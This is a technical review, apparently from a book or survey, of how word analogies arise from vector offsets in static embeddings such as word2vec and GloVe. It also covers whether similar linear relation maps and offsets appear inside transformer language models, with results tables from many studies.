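| Candidate | With England | With London | With Baghdad | Sum score | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
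| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq resembles England more than Mosul does, since both are countries, but the much larger similarities to Baghdad outweigh this. Levy and Goldberg's remedy is to multiply and divide:

cos(x, a′) cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Word2vec cosines can be negative, so they are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying similarities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the proportional differences between them matter instead of the absolute ones, and Iraq gets the highest score.

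They also tried a rule that uses only the direction of the offset. It returns the word x with the highest cos(x − b, a′ − a), however far x is from b. The table gives the accuracy of all three rules on Mikolov and colleagues' questions.

| Rule | word2vec | Long PMI vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 62.7% | 45.1% |
| Product | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Direction only | 14.5% | 0.8% |

Changing the formula raised the long vectors' score by 23 percentage points, so an analogy score depends on the scoring rule as well as the vectors. The direction rule fails because a large vocabulary contains many words that lie in roughly the right direction from b but far away. In the "king" example, Levy and Goldberg expect it to find feminine words that may not be royal. Another test supplies a short list of related word pairs to rank. On that test, with word2vec vectors, the direction rule scored 44.8% and the sum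 scored 38.5%. Offset directions therefore carry some information about relations, but they are not enough to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

### Correct answers without a shared offset

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, rearrange the score to separate the offset from the rest. If o is the example's offset, a′ − a, then

(b + o) · x = b · x + o · (x − b) + o · b

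The last term is the same for every candidate, so only the first two affect the ranking. The first measures how close the candidate is to b, and the second how well its offset from b matches the example's offset.

Suppose the question is "apple is to apples as banana is to what?", and "banana" has a cosine of 0.75 with "bananas" and 0.6 with "mango". If the offset from "apple" to "apples" is at right angles to the offsets from "banana" to both candidates, the offset term is zero for both. "Bananas" then scores 0.75 and "mango" 0.6, so the test selects "bananas" even though the two singular-plural pairs have no offset in common. Fournier and colleagues measured the terms for 40 relations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The average offset term was always positive but almost always smaller than the closeness term.

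Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how many analogy questions one can answer without the offset. He trained three sets of skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and other web text, with context windows of 2, 5 and 10 words on each side. He compared the usual sum with two simpler rules, one that returns the nearest neighbour of b and one that leaves out a and returns the word closest to a′ + b.

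| Rule | Window 2 | Window 5 | Window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum, a′ − a + b | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Without a | 12% | 31% | 32% |
| Nearest neighbour of b | 11% | 24% | 25% |

The full sum did better than the simpler rules in every category, so the offset does contribute, though the size of its contribution varied widely. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of the singular was correct 70% of the time with the middle window, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the correct answer 45% of the time. The vectors with the smallest window had the lowest overall accuracy but the largest gain over the simpler rules, so they provide the best evidence for shared offsets.

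Linzen also reversed the questions, for example from "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" to "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?". This changes only the sign of the offset, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. As we saw with the error terms, the drop must come mainly from the competing words. Each city has only one state, but a state has many cities that could rank above the expected one. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change for the nearest-neighbour rule, which also suggests that the answer's neighbourhood matters.

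### Dependence on distance

Mikolov and colleagues' questions cover only 14 categories. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduces a broader set, BATS, with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. Ten relations are inflections (follow, followed), ten are derivations, which form new words (happy, happiness), ten are dictionary relations, such as synonyms and part-whole pairs, and ten are facts about the world, such as capitals and animal sounds.

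*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used BATS to measure how the accuracy of published GloVe and word2vec vectors depends on the cosine between b and the correct answer.

| Cosine of b and correct answer | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 77.3% | 78.1% |

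The product rule showed the same trend. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) still lists this dependence among the method's known problems.

The trend does not prove that closeness alone produces the correct answers. Different forms of one word tend to be close together, but they may also have unusually regular offsets, since a relation whose pairs differ in only one respect would have both properties. Rogers and colleagues give an example in which the distance stays fixed. They searched for "remarry" from "marry" using ten example pairs, each made up of a verb and its "re-" form. Only "apply is to reapply" gave the correct answer. "Acquire is to reacquire" led to "fiancée", "engage is to reengage" to "eloped", and "invest is to reinvest" to "marries". Since "marry" and "remarry" were the same distance apart each time, the different answers must come from the offsets of the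 example pairs. The margins were often small, however. With "invest", "marries" had a cosine of 0.59 with the sum, and "remarry" had 0.57.

### Allowing the question words as answers

When Linzen allowed the three question words as answers, the word nearest to the sum was b in 93% of cases and a′ in 5%. A sum like king − man + woman is therefore usually nearest to one of the words in the question.

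Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) measured the effect on accuracy with the Google News vectors in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. On Mikolov and colleagues' questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% with the sum and from 75% to 47% with the product. On BATS, Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.0% with GloVe and the sum.

One explanation is that the offset is too short to leave the neighbourhood of b. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, both suggest this. Fournier and colleagues reject it, because they found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The actual reason is that the offsets are not parallel enough, and we can calculate how parallel they would need to be. The correct answer b′ beats b if

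(b + o) · (b′ − b) > 0

For vectors of length one, b · (b′ − b) equals cos(b, b′) − 1, so the condition becomes

o · (b′ − b) > 1 − cos(b, b′)

The squared length of b′ − b is 2(1 − cos(b, b′)), which is twice the right-hand side. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore be greater than 0.5 for b′ to score higher than b. Inflections have the most parallel offsets of the four types in BATS, and their average cosine in word2vec is only about 0.3. That is still well above the average for unrelated offsets, which is zero. So the fact that analogy tests often return b shows that offsets are not nearly identical, but it is compatible with a weaker shared direction.

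Removing the question words from the possible answers can also cause errors. For "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is "white", which is excluded because it appears in the question. Rogers and colleagues found that GloVe's accuracy on BATS was 60.4% when a′ and the correct answer had a cosine between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 10.0% when the cosine was 0.9 or more. They attribute the drop to questions of this kind.

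The same rule, which prevents words in the question from being returned as answers, has distorted research on social bias. Nissim and colleagues found that "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gives "nurse" under this rule, a result often cited as proof that embeddings contain gender stereotypes, but gives "doctor" without it. Likewise, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gives "homemaker" with the rule and "computer programmer" without it. They accept that word embeddings contain human biases, but say other methods detect these more reliably than analogies do.

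Researchers can easily find the analogies they expect. In one study of racial bias, the researchers accidentally ran their queries in reverse, but they still found apparent examples of the bias they were looking for by searching further down the list of answers. In a later version of the study, one reported answer had an average rank of 7,172.

### Clusters that resemble offsets

Schluter objects to both the test's procedure and the assumption behind it. Training groups together words that occur in similar contexts, so "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" should form one cluster and "French", "Spanish" and "Danish" another. She sees no reason why the step from "Dane" to "Danish" should match the step from "Frenchman" to "French". Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would leave the average similarity within each cluster unchanged, but the analogies would fail. She concludes that analogies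 arise more or less by chance.

Her argument shows that a good similarity score does not guarantee good analogies, but not that training leaves the pairing to chance. Training fits much more than the average similarity within clusters. "Dane" and "Danish" probably both occur often near "Copenhagen", so swapping the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" would fit the co-occurrence counts worse. The attribute model also gives a reason for the two steps to match, if a word's nationality affects co-occurrence independently of whether the word names a person or a language.

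Schluter's point about clusters explains why some pictures of parallel offsets are misleading. They usually show a projection onto the first two principal components. If these components are computed only from the words in two clusters, such as countries and capitals, the first tends to run from one cluster to the other. The lines between pairs then look nearly parallel even if each country is joined to the wrong capital.

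Clusters can make offsets partly parallel in the full space as well. Suppose each country's vector is the centre of the country cluster, A, plus a part of its own, and each capital's vector is the centre of the capital cluster, B, plus a part of its own. Then every offset from a country to a capital contains B − A, even for a mismatched pair such as France and Beijing. Offsets for correct pairs can be more parallel than those for mismatched pairs, because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may share a French component that cancels when we subtract.

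Fournier and colleagues define two measures based on this distinction. Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation's word pairs. Pairing consistency is the probability that the cosine between two correct offsets exceeds the cosine between two offsets from shuffled pairs, in which each first word is matched with another pair's second word. This probability is averaged over 50 shuffles. A value of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that the correct offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones. Neither measure involves searching for the nearest word, so excluding the question words does not affect them.

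The table gives the results for word2vec on BATS, averaged over the ten relations of each type. The last column is the accuracy on the standard test.

| Type of relation | Concentration, correct pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 68.6% |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 15.8% |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 19.8% |
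| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6.3% |

For facts about the world, shuffling the pairs hardly reduces the concentration, so most of the parallelism comes from the clusters. Pairing first words from one factual relation with second words from another gave an even higher concentration of 0.260. For inflections, however, shuffling removes more than half of the concentration. Pairs of words chosen at random had a concentration of zero.

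The average cosines between offsets are low even for inflections. They look higher when researchers compare each offset with the average direction instead of with the other offsets. Arora and colleagues, and also Lee, compared offsets with a similar main direction. Fournier and colleagues show that, for 50 pairs, an average cosine of 0.295 between offsets corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.56 with the average direction. Even 50 unrelated offsets have an average cosine of about 0.14 with their own average direction.

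The standard test and pairing consistency can rank embeddings in opposite orders. On inflections, ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on external knowledge about words, had lower accuracy than word2vec (36.0% to 68.6%) but higher pairing consistency (0.924 to 0.851). It also did better than word2vec on the other three types. GloVe was slightly above word2vec throughout.

Pairing consistency measures whether the offsets between correctly paired words are more parallel than those between shuffled pairs. It does not measure how accurately one offset predicts another, so a relation can score well even if adding its offset seldom gives the right word.

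### Offsets and human judgements

Parallel offsets should also correspond to relations that people find similar. Chen and colleagues collected ratings that test this without a search through the vocabulary. For each of ten relation types, they took 30 word pairs and formed all 435 comparisons between them. They added 1,850 comparisons between different relations so that people would use the whole scale. After exclusions, 665 participants rated how similar the two relations in each comparison were, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.0 for pairs with the same relation and 2.7 for pairs with relations of different types.

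The cosine between offsets failed completely for synonyms, contrasts, and pairs such as fire and cold, where the second word names a quality that the first lacks. Chen and colleagues also tried the straight-line distance between offsets, which takes their lengths into account. This improved the results for contrasts and for pairs like fire and cold, but they were still worse than for most other types. Distance worked very well for pairs such as library and book, which link a place or time to something found there. No single way of comparing offsets matched people's judgements for every type.

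Two further experiments tested properties that every comparison of offsets by cosine or distance must have. The first tested symmetry, which means that swapping the two word pairs doesn't change the result. About 50 people rated each of 500 comparisons in each order. The order made a statistically significant difference for 77 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Ratings averaged 4.76 when "angry, smile" came before "exhausted, run" but only 2.36 in the opposite order. People who see "angry, smile" first may think that an angry person does not want to smile and an exhausted person does not want to run. People who see "exhausted, run" first may think that running exhausts people, a relation that doesn't hold between smiling and anger.

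The second property is the triangle inequality, which means that two offsets cannot be very far from each other if each is close to a third. People readily matched "nurse, patient" with "mother, baby", and "mother, baby" with "frog, tadpole", but not "nurse, patient" with "frog, tadpole". Across 12 such sets, they gave the two good analogies average ratings of 5.44 and 5.43, and the remaining one 2.99. Word2vec and GloVe scores did not differ significantly between the three.

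Mothers both care for babies and produce them, but one offset has to represent both relations, as with "kitten" and "cat". Chen and colleagues conclude that better embeddings cannot solve this problem. Changing how we compare the pairs might solve it. If we first project the vectors onto the features that matter for a particular relation, "mother, baby" can match one pair through care and another through parenthood. If the first pair determines the projection, the order of the pairs can also affect the result.

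### Relations with and without a common offset

The averages for the four types in BATS hide large differences between relations. Gladkova and colleagues give results for each relation using 1,000-dimensional vectors from a factorised PMI matrix. The table shows some of the best and worst results for a context window of three words.

| Type | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflections | student, students 71%; follow, following 71%; strong, stronger 61% | follows, followed 25%; following, follows 20% |
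| Derivations | create, recreate 24%; usual, usually 18% | bake, baker 2%; life, lifeless 0% |
| Facts about the world | Athens, Greece 77%; Bolivia, Spanish 28%; actor, actress 25% | cat, kitten 2%; fox, den 0% |
| Dictionary relations | up, down 33%; sofa, couch 16% | car, engine 3%; player, team 0% |

GloVe showed a similar pattern, scoring 80.4% on Mikolov and colleagues' questions but only 28.5% on BATS. Capitals, one of the easiest relations, make up 57% of the semantic questions in the older set. A typical error on BATS was to return another form of a word in the question. For "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the vectors gave "potatoes" instead of "brown", as we would expect if closeness to b (here, "potato") dominates the score.

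Low accuracy can also result from relying on one example pair. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, compared the usual method with two that learn from almost all of a relation's 50 pairs. The first adds the difference between the average second word and the average first word, which is the same as the average offset. The second trains a classifier to recognise the class of possible answers, such as words for women. It then multiplies each candidate's probability of belonging to that class by its similarity to b. To find "queen", it therefore looks for the word closest to "king" that is likely to denote a woman. These are the results for skip-gram on BATS:

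| Type of relation | One offset | Average offset | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivations | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Facts about the world | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

Averaging helps with inflections and facts, where the offsets have a common part, but barely helps with dictionary relations. The classifier's success with derivations shows that the vectors contain far more information about these relations than a single offset can retrieve. But the classifier needs only a recognisable class of answers and an answer close to b, so its success is not evidence for a shared offset.

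*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova et al., 2016) classified the offsets themselves. It used spectral clustering to group similar offsets without labels, and support vector machines to learn to separate labelled groups. Gladkova and colleagues describe its collection as having 18 relations with 58 to 3,163 word pairs each, including ten semantic relations, four grammatical ones and collective nouns for animals. Rogers and colleagues cite the paper as part of the evidence that synonyms and opposites are particularly difficult.

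Classifying offsets removes the need to search for a nearest word, but clusters are still a problem. An offset from a country to a capital usually differs from an offset between two forms of a verb, even if the capital is the wrong one. A classifier could therefore identify the relation even if the offsets had no pairing consistency. Shuffled pairs are a stricter test, so Fournier and colleagues' results are the best guide to which types of relation have a common offset.

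By that standard, inflections clearly have a relation vector, although it makes up only part of the difference between the words in each pair. The evidence for derivations is weaker but still clear, and the standard analogy test understates it. Word2vec has lower accuracy on that test for derivations than for facts about the world, even though its pairing consistency is higher for derivations.

For most factual relations, analogy tests show little more than a difference between two clusters. Capitals may be an exception, since their accuracy is far above that of other facts. Linzen found that leaving *a* out of the calculation preserved much less of this accuracy with a context window of two words than with a window of ten, so the offset seems to matter for capitals. But accuracy dropped sharply when he reversed the questions, which shows that the high scores also depend on which other words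 could be chosen instead of the answer.

Dictionary relations have almost no common offset. Their average cosine is 0.031, and their pairing consistency is barely above chance. Opposites such as "up" and "down" reach 33% accuracy, probably because their vectors are close to each other. The low scores for parts and members fit the earlier argument that the difference between a whole and its parts varies from one whole to another.

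## Whether the same relation geometry appears in language models

A language model starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), as a static embedding does, but then updates that vector based on context. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token's vector passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network adds a further vector. "Bank" therefore has different vectors in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", and both change from layer to layer.

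Training also uses more than word pairs. Most language models learn to predict the next token from all the text before it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, write the prediction as follows. The text x produces a final-layer vector f(x), each token y has a fixed output vector g(y), and

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This is the formula of the original skip-gram, except that f(x) depends on the whole preceding text instead of one target word.

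Part of the static theory therefore still holds for the output vectors. The inner product of f(x) with g(king) − g(queen) is the logarithm of p(king|x)/p(queen|x). If the vectors f(x) span the space, the output vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram only if this ratio equals p(man|x)/p(woman|x) for every text x. This is the same ratio condition as in the static theory, but it is harder to satisfy when x is a whole passage. For example, after "Long live the", who is on the throne affects the ratio of "king" to "queen" but not the ratio of "man" to "woman".

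No such formula explains what inner products measure in the middle layers. The vectors there also encode much besides meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) notes that a model may encode that "boat" starts with "b", is lowercase and rhymes with "coat". It argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only after projecting the vectors onto the subspace that encodes meaning.

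Experiments on these vectors can support three separate claims. The first is that a map recovers the related word from a word's vector. The second is that the model relies on what the map captures, which researchers can test only by changing the vectors and observing the output. The third is that co-occurrence statistics in the training text produced the pattern.

### Early evidence for offsets and affine maps

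Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for offsets inside GPT-2 Medium. After every layer, they compared the model's vector for the next word with the output vectors of the words in its vocabulary. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the best match was "Poland" up to layer 18. The feed-forward network in layer 19 then added a vector that changed the best match to "Warsaw".

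They saved this added vector and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs of several layers while the model read repeated nonsense such as "table mug free China". Although the text contained no request for a capital, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third on average, and came first in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for the past tense in 7.8%.

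A single vector worked for many countries and changed the output, which is evidence that the model can use a shared offset, but the evidence is weak because the success rates were low. The effects on capitals and past tenses were also smaller in the larger model GPT-J. The vector may only push the output towards capital cities in general. Added to a vector close to "China", such a push could produce "Beijing", just as clusters can produce correct analogies in static embeddings. One error, Vienna as the capital of Armenia, is what we would expect from such a push. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations.

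Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more general map. They took the vector s of a subject, such as Miles Davis, from a middle layer and used βWs + b to approximate the final vector that predicts "trumpet". The entries of the matrix W are derivatives, averaged over eight examples, that measure how much each coordinate of the final vector changes when a coordinate of s changes slightly. The constant β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the change.

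Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same first token. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations, and an offset alone did worse. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. They could read out a person's sport from layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness collapsed in later layers. They suggest that later layers discard information about the subject in favour of predicting the next word.

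### Matrices for word forms

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the map's matrix and offset separately and together on the BATS analogy set. In GPT-J, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90% on 14 relations between word forms, and adding the offset raised it only to 95%. On the other relations, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full map 61%. Offsets alone could not reproduce the word forms. Results were similar in Llama-7b.

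These results do not necessarily contradict the static case, in which inflections have the clearest common offset. A static offset connects two vectors from the same table, whereas these maps go from layers 3–9 to the final layer. If the model represents the same feature along different directions in different layers, even repeating a word requires a matrix. The results support a matrix between layers, but "cat" and "cats" could still differ by a shared offset within one layer.

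Some of the scores also overstate what the matrix achieves, because only the first token has to match. For pairs such as "happy" and "happiness", the matrix's top prediction was the full noun in 7 cases and just the stem in 35. The 50 words beginning with "un-" have only seven different first tokens. Plurals are better evidence, because all 42 predictions that Xia and Kalita checked were complete, and their examples include "women" and "children". In a test on German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese plurals, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. Xia and Kalita tested only readout, not whether the model uses the matrix.

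Valer and colleagues avoid derivatives by training a linear classifier to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from a sentence's vector alone. When the question was whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, the classifier's KL divergence from the model's probabilities was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.23 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The results also varied with the layer and the wording of the question. The classifier recovers the model's answers whether or not they are right. For example, Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but the classifier could still approximately recover its wrong answers from the middle layers.

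### Two matrices that send related words to one vector

In September 2026, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, proposed a definition that covers both static embeddings and language models. A relation is linear if there are two matrices L and R such that

L e₁ = R e₂

holds for the vectors e₁ and e₂ of related words and for no others. To measure how nearly a relation meets this definition, they minimise the average squared length of L e₁ − R e₂ over the related pairs, while keeping it at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. They extended BATS to 100 or more pairs per relation and compared GloVe with two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

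| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the world | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that word forms have near-perfect linear encodings, but the errors of zero are weak evidence for this. Joining the two GloVe vectors of a pair gives a list of 600 numbers, and no derivation has more than 202 related pairs, so at least 398 directions are at right angles to every related pair. Matrices built from these directions give the related pairs an error of exactly zero, and scaling the matrices up raises the error of the unrelated pairs above 1. For one-to-one relations, this would work even with random vectors and random partners. This is the same problem as fitting one matrix to too few pairs, and they did not test the matrices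 on new pairs.

The higher errors also have an algebraic explanation. Suppose the related pairs include India with Hindi, India with English, and Canada with English. The definition then requires L(India), R(Hindi), R(English) and L(Canada) to be the same vector, so Canada would also have to be related to Hindi. No embedding can therefore satisfy the definition for this list. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that English fitted less well than Hindi as a language of India, which follows from English being paired with many other countries. The study therefore supports using two matrices only in that such matrices exist, and it provides little evidence about how the models represent relations.

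### Similar patterns of differences in distant domains

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (November 2026) tested, without fitting a map, whether the model Gemma 2 2B arranges words for states of water in the same way as temperatures in degrees Celsius. For each concept, they averaged the model's internal vectors over 72 texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over texts that did not. They then took differences within each domain, such as "boiling water" minus "icy water" and 100 °C minus 1 °C.

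Their 18 water words gave 49 differences from colder to warmer. Within each domain, they computed the cosine distance between every two differences, and they correlated the rankings of these distances across domains. At layer 10, the correlation was 0.62. When they shuffled the labels, the correlation averaged 0.31 and was below 0.41 in 95% of the shuffles. But the average cosine between a water difference and the matching temperature difference was 0.07. Even within a domain, the average cosine between differences was only 0.16 for water and 0.24 for temperature.

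The two domains therefore share almost no offset for "warmer", only a similar pattern of differences. That similarity may arise because both domains are ordered scales. Any ordered sequence whose associations fade with distance tends to form a similar curve, as years do in static embeddings. Shuffling the labels destroys the order, so the shuffled baseline cannot rule out that water words would match an unrelated scale, such as years, equally well.

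That objection applies less to metaphors such as "argument is war", which links "attack" to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The patterns for this metaphor also matched in Gemma and in two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3. The match for "ideas are food" was less reliable. At layer 10, it was no longer significant after Cowley and colleagues removed one poor pair. Only two of ten comparisons between professions, such as medicine and law, were significant.

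Metaphors also show some common offset. At layer 10, the average cosine between matching differences was 0.23 for size and importance, 0.12 for war and argument, and 0.11 for food and ideas, all higher than shuffling would explain. For comparison, inflections in word2vec average about 0.3. Cowley and colleagues did not test whether the model uses any of these patterns.

### What the matrix and the offset contribute

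*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) splits the affine maps for relations in OLMo-3-7B into matrices and offsets. It then combines one relation's offset with the matrix of another relation that has the same subjects, and counts how often the combined map gives the correct answer.

| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Offset alone |
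|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country and largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete and position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete and sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

In all 22 countries, the capital is not the largest city, so an answer that is correct for one relation is wrong for the other. The capital offset still produced 12 capitals when combined with the matrix for largest cities. In these maps, the matrix mostly supplies information specific to the subject, and the offset selects the relation. The static account of context shifts also combines a projection with an offset. The result also fits Xia and Kalita's finding that factual relations need an offset more than word forms do, although two pairs of relations are a small sample.

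Rohweder and colleagues also predicted, without using the relation, how faithful each map would be. They gave the model a subject followed by "is known for" and measured how highly a linear readout ranked the relation's correct answer. Across 28 relations, this rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A person's father may be hard to read out because his name is not readily available in the person's vector, not because fatherhood is a complicated relation. The prediction failed for relations with few possible answers, such as gender.

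Matching the model's first token is a weak test here too. When the model was asked where 91 people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map can match that token without encoding which university the person attended.

### Whether the model uses the maps

A model can contain a pattern it doesn't use, such as the circle of months, which Llama doesn't need for calculating with months. To test for this, Hernandez and colleagues reversed their maps. They calculated which change to the vector of Miles Davis should change the map's output from "trumpet" to "guitar", made that change inside the model, and checked whether the model then answered "guitar".

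For relations with good maps, these edits worked about as well as replacing the vector with that of a real guitarist. Across relations, the success of the edits correlated with faithfulness at 0.84 when the layer and other settings were chosen for the best edits. The correlation was much weaker when the settings were chosen for the best faithfulness, so a map that reads out a relation well isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

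The edits are good evidence that the model's answer depends on the directions the map identifies. Because the matrix consists of the model's own derivatives, a tiny step in the calculated direction must change the output roughly as predicted. It is more informative that steps large enough to change the answer also work.

Researchers can also influence which relation a model applies by adding one vector, called a function vector, to its activations. To make one, they average the output of each of about ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) while the model reads examples of a relation, then sum these averages. Adding the function vector for opposites makes the model more likely to follow "rich" with "poor", even without examples in the prompt. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) improved such vectors in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function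 Vectors* by training them on about 20 word pairs while leaving the model unchanged.

A function vector differs from a static offset because the model still applies its remaining layers after adding the vector. These layers are non-linear and can treat each word differently. The vector may therefore act as an instruction to find a word's opposite, which, unlike a shared offset, can take either word in a pair to the other.

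### Whether co-occurrence causes the maps

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of affine maps for 24 factual relations with how often each relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They tested each model at eight stages of training and measured quality by the success of edits.

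Edit success correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Average success exceeded 90% for relations whose pairs co-occurred at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, how early in training a relation reached this number made little difference.

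These are correlations, and models learn frequent facts more easily whether or not they represent them linearly. Edit success also closely followed the models' accuracy. One exception suggests that frequency matters for linearity in particular. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time, and these star-constellation pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

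Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where the rank correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness was 0.46. The frequency of the objects alone correlated more strongly with faithfulness, at 0.57. The two studies use different models and measures of quality, so their figures are not directly comparable.

The attribute model explains offsets by words' associations with the whole vocabulary. Neither result tests this explanation, because both co-occurrence counts cover only direct pairings of the related words. To test it, researchers would have to train language models on text without those pairings, as Chiang and colleagues did with static embeddings.

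### How strict the conditions for analogies become

Theory can show when co-occurrence would be enough to produce analogies. Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, studied a model with one single-head attention layer, trained to fill in a hidden word. They proved that its training objective is the same as that of CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, except in how it weights words. CBOW weights every neighbour in the window equally, whereas attention gives each word a weight that depends on the sentence.

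For CBOW, they extended Allen and Hospedales's argument. Again, {woman, king} must paraphrase {man, queen}, and the words within each pair must depend little on each other. The two pairs must also be about equally common. For the attention model, the same conditions must hold for co-occurrences weighted by attention, along with two additional conditions.

The table of weighted co-occurrences must be nearly symmetric, which requires words that occur together to attract similar amounts of attention. If "king" attracts four times as much attention as "the", then in a sentence containing both, "king" counts about four times as much towards predicting "the" as "the" does towards predicting "king".

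Even then, the parallelogram holds only for transformed versions of the token vectors. It holds for the token vectors themselves only if another quantity, calculated from the attention weights, is about the same for every word. This happens if all words receive equal attention, but the model is then approximately CBOW. The proof therefore guarantees analogies mainly where attention makes little difference.

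These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and real models have many layers. Wibisono and Wang also tested the input vectors of BERT, a full-sized model trained to fill in hidden words. BERT answered 72.7% of analogy questions correctly, compared with 70.8% for GloVe and 56.3% for CBOW. Vocabulary size affects accuracy and differs between the models, so Wibisono and Wang prefer to compare them by the average cosine between the predicted point and the correct answer. This average was 0.58 for BERT, 0.61 for GloVe and 0.56 for CBOW. BERT's input vectors show analogies about as clearly as static embeddings do, but the theory does not explain why.
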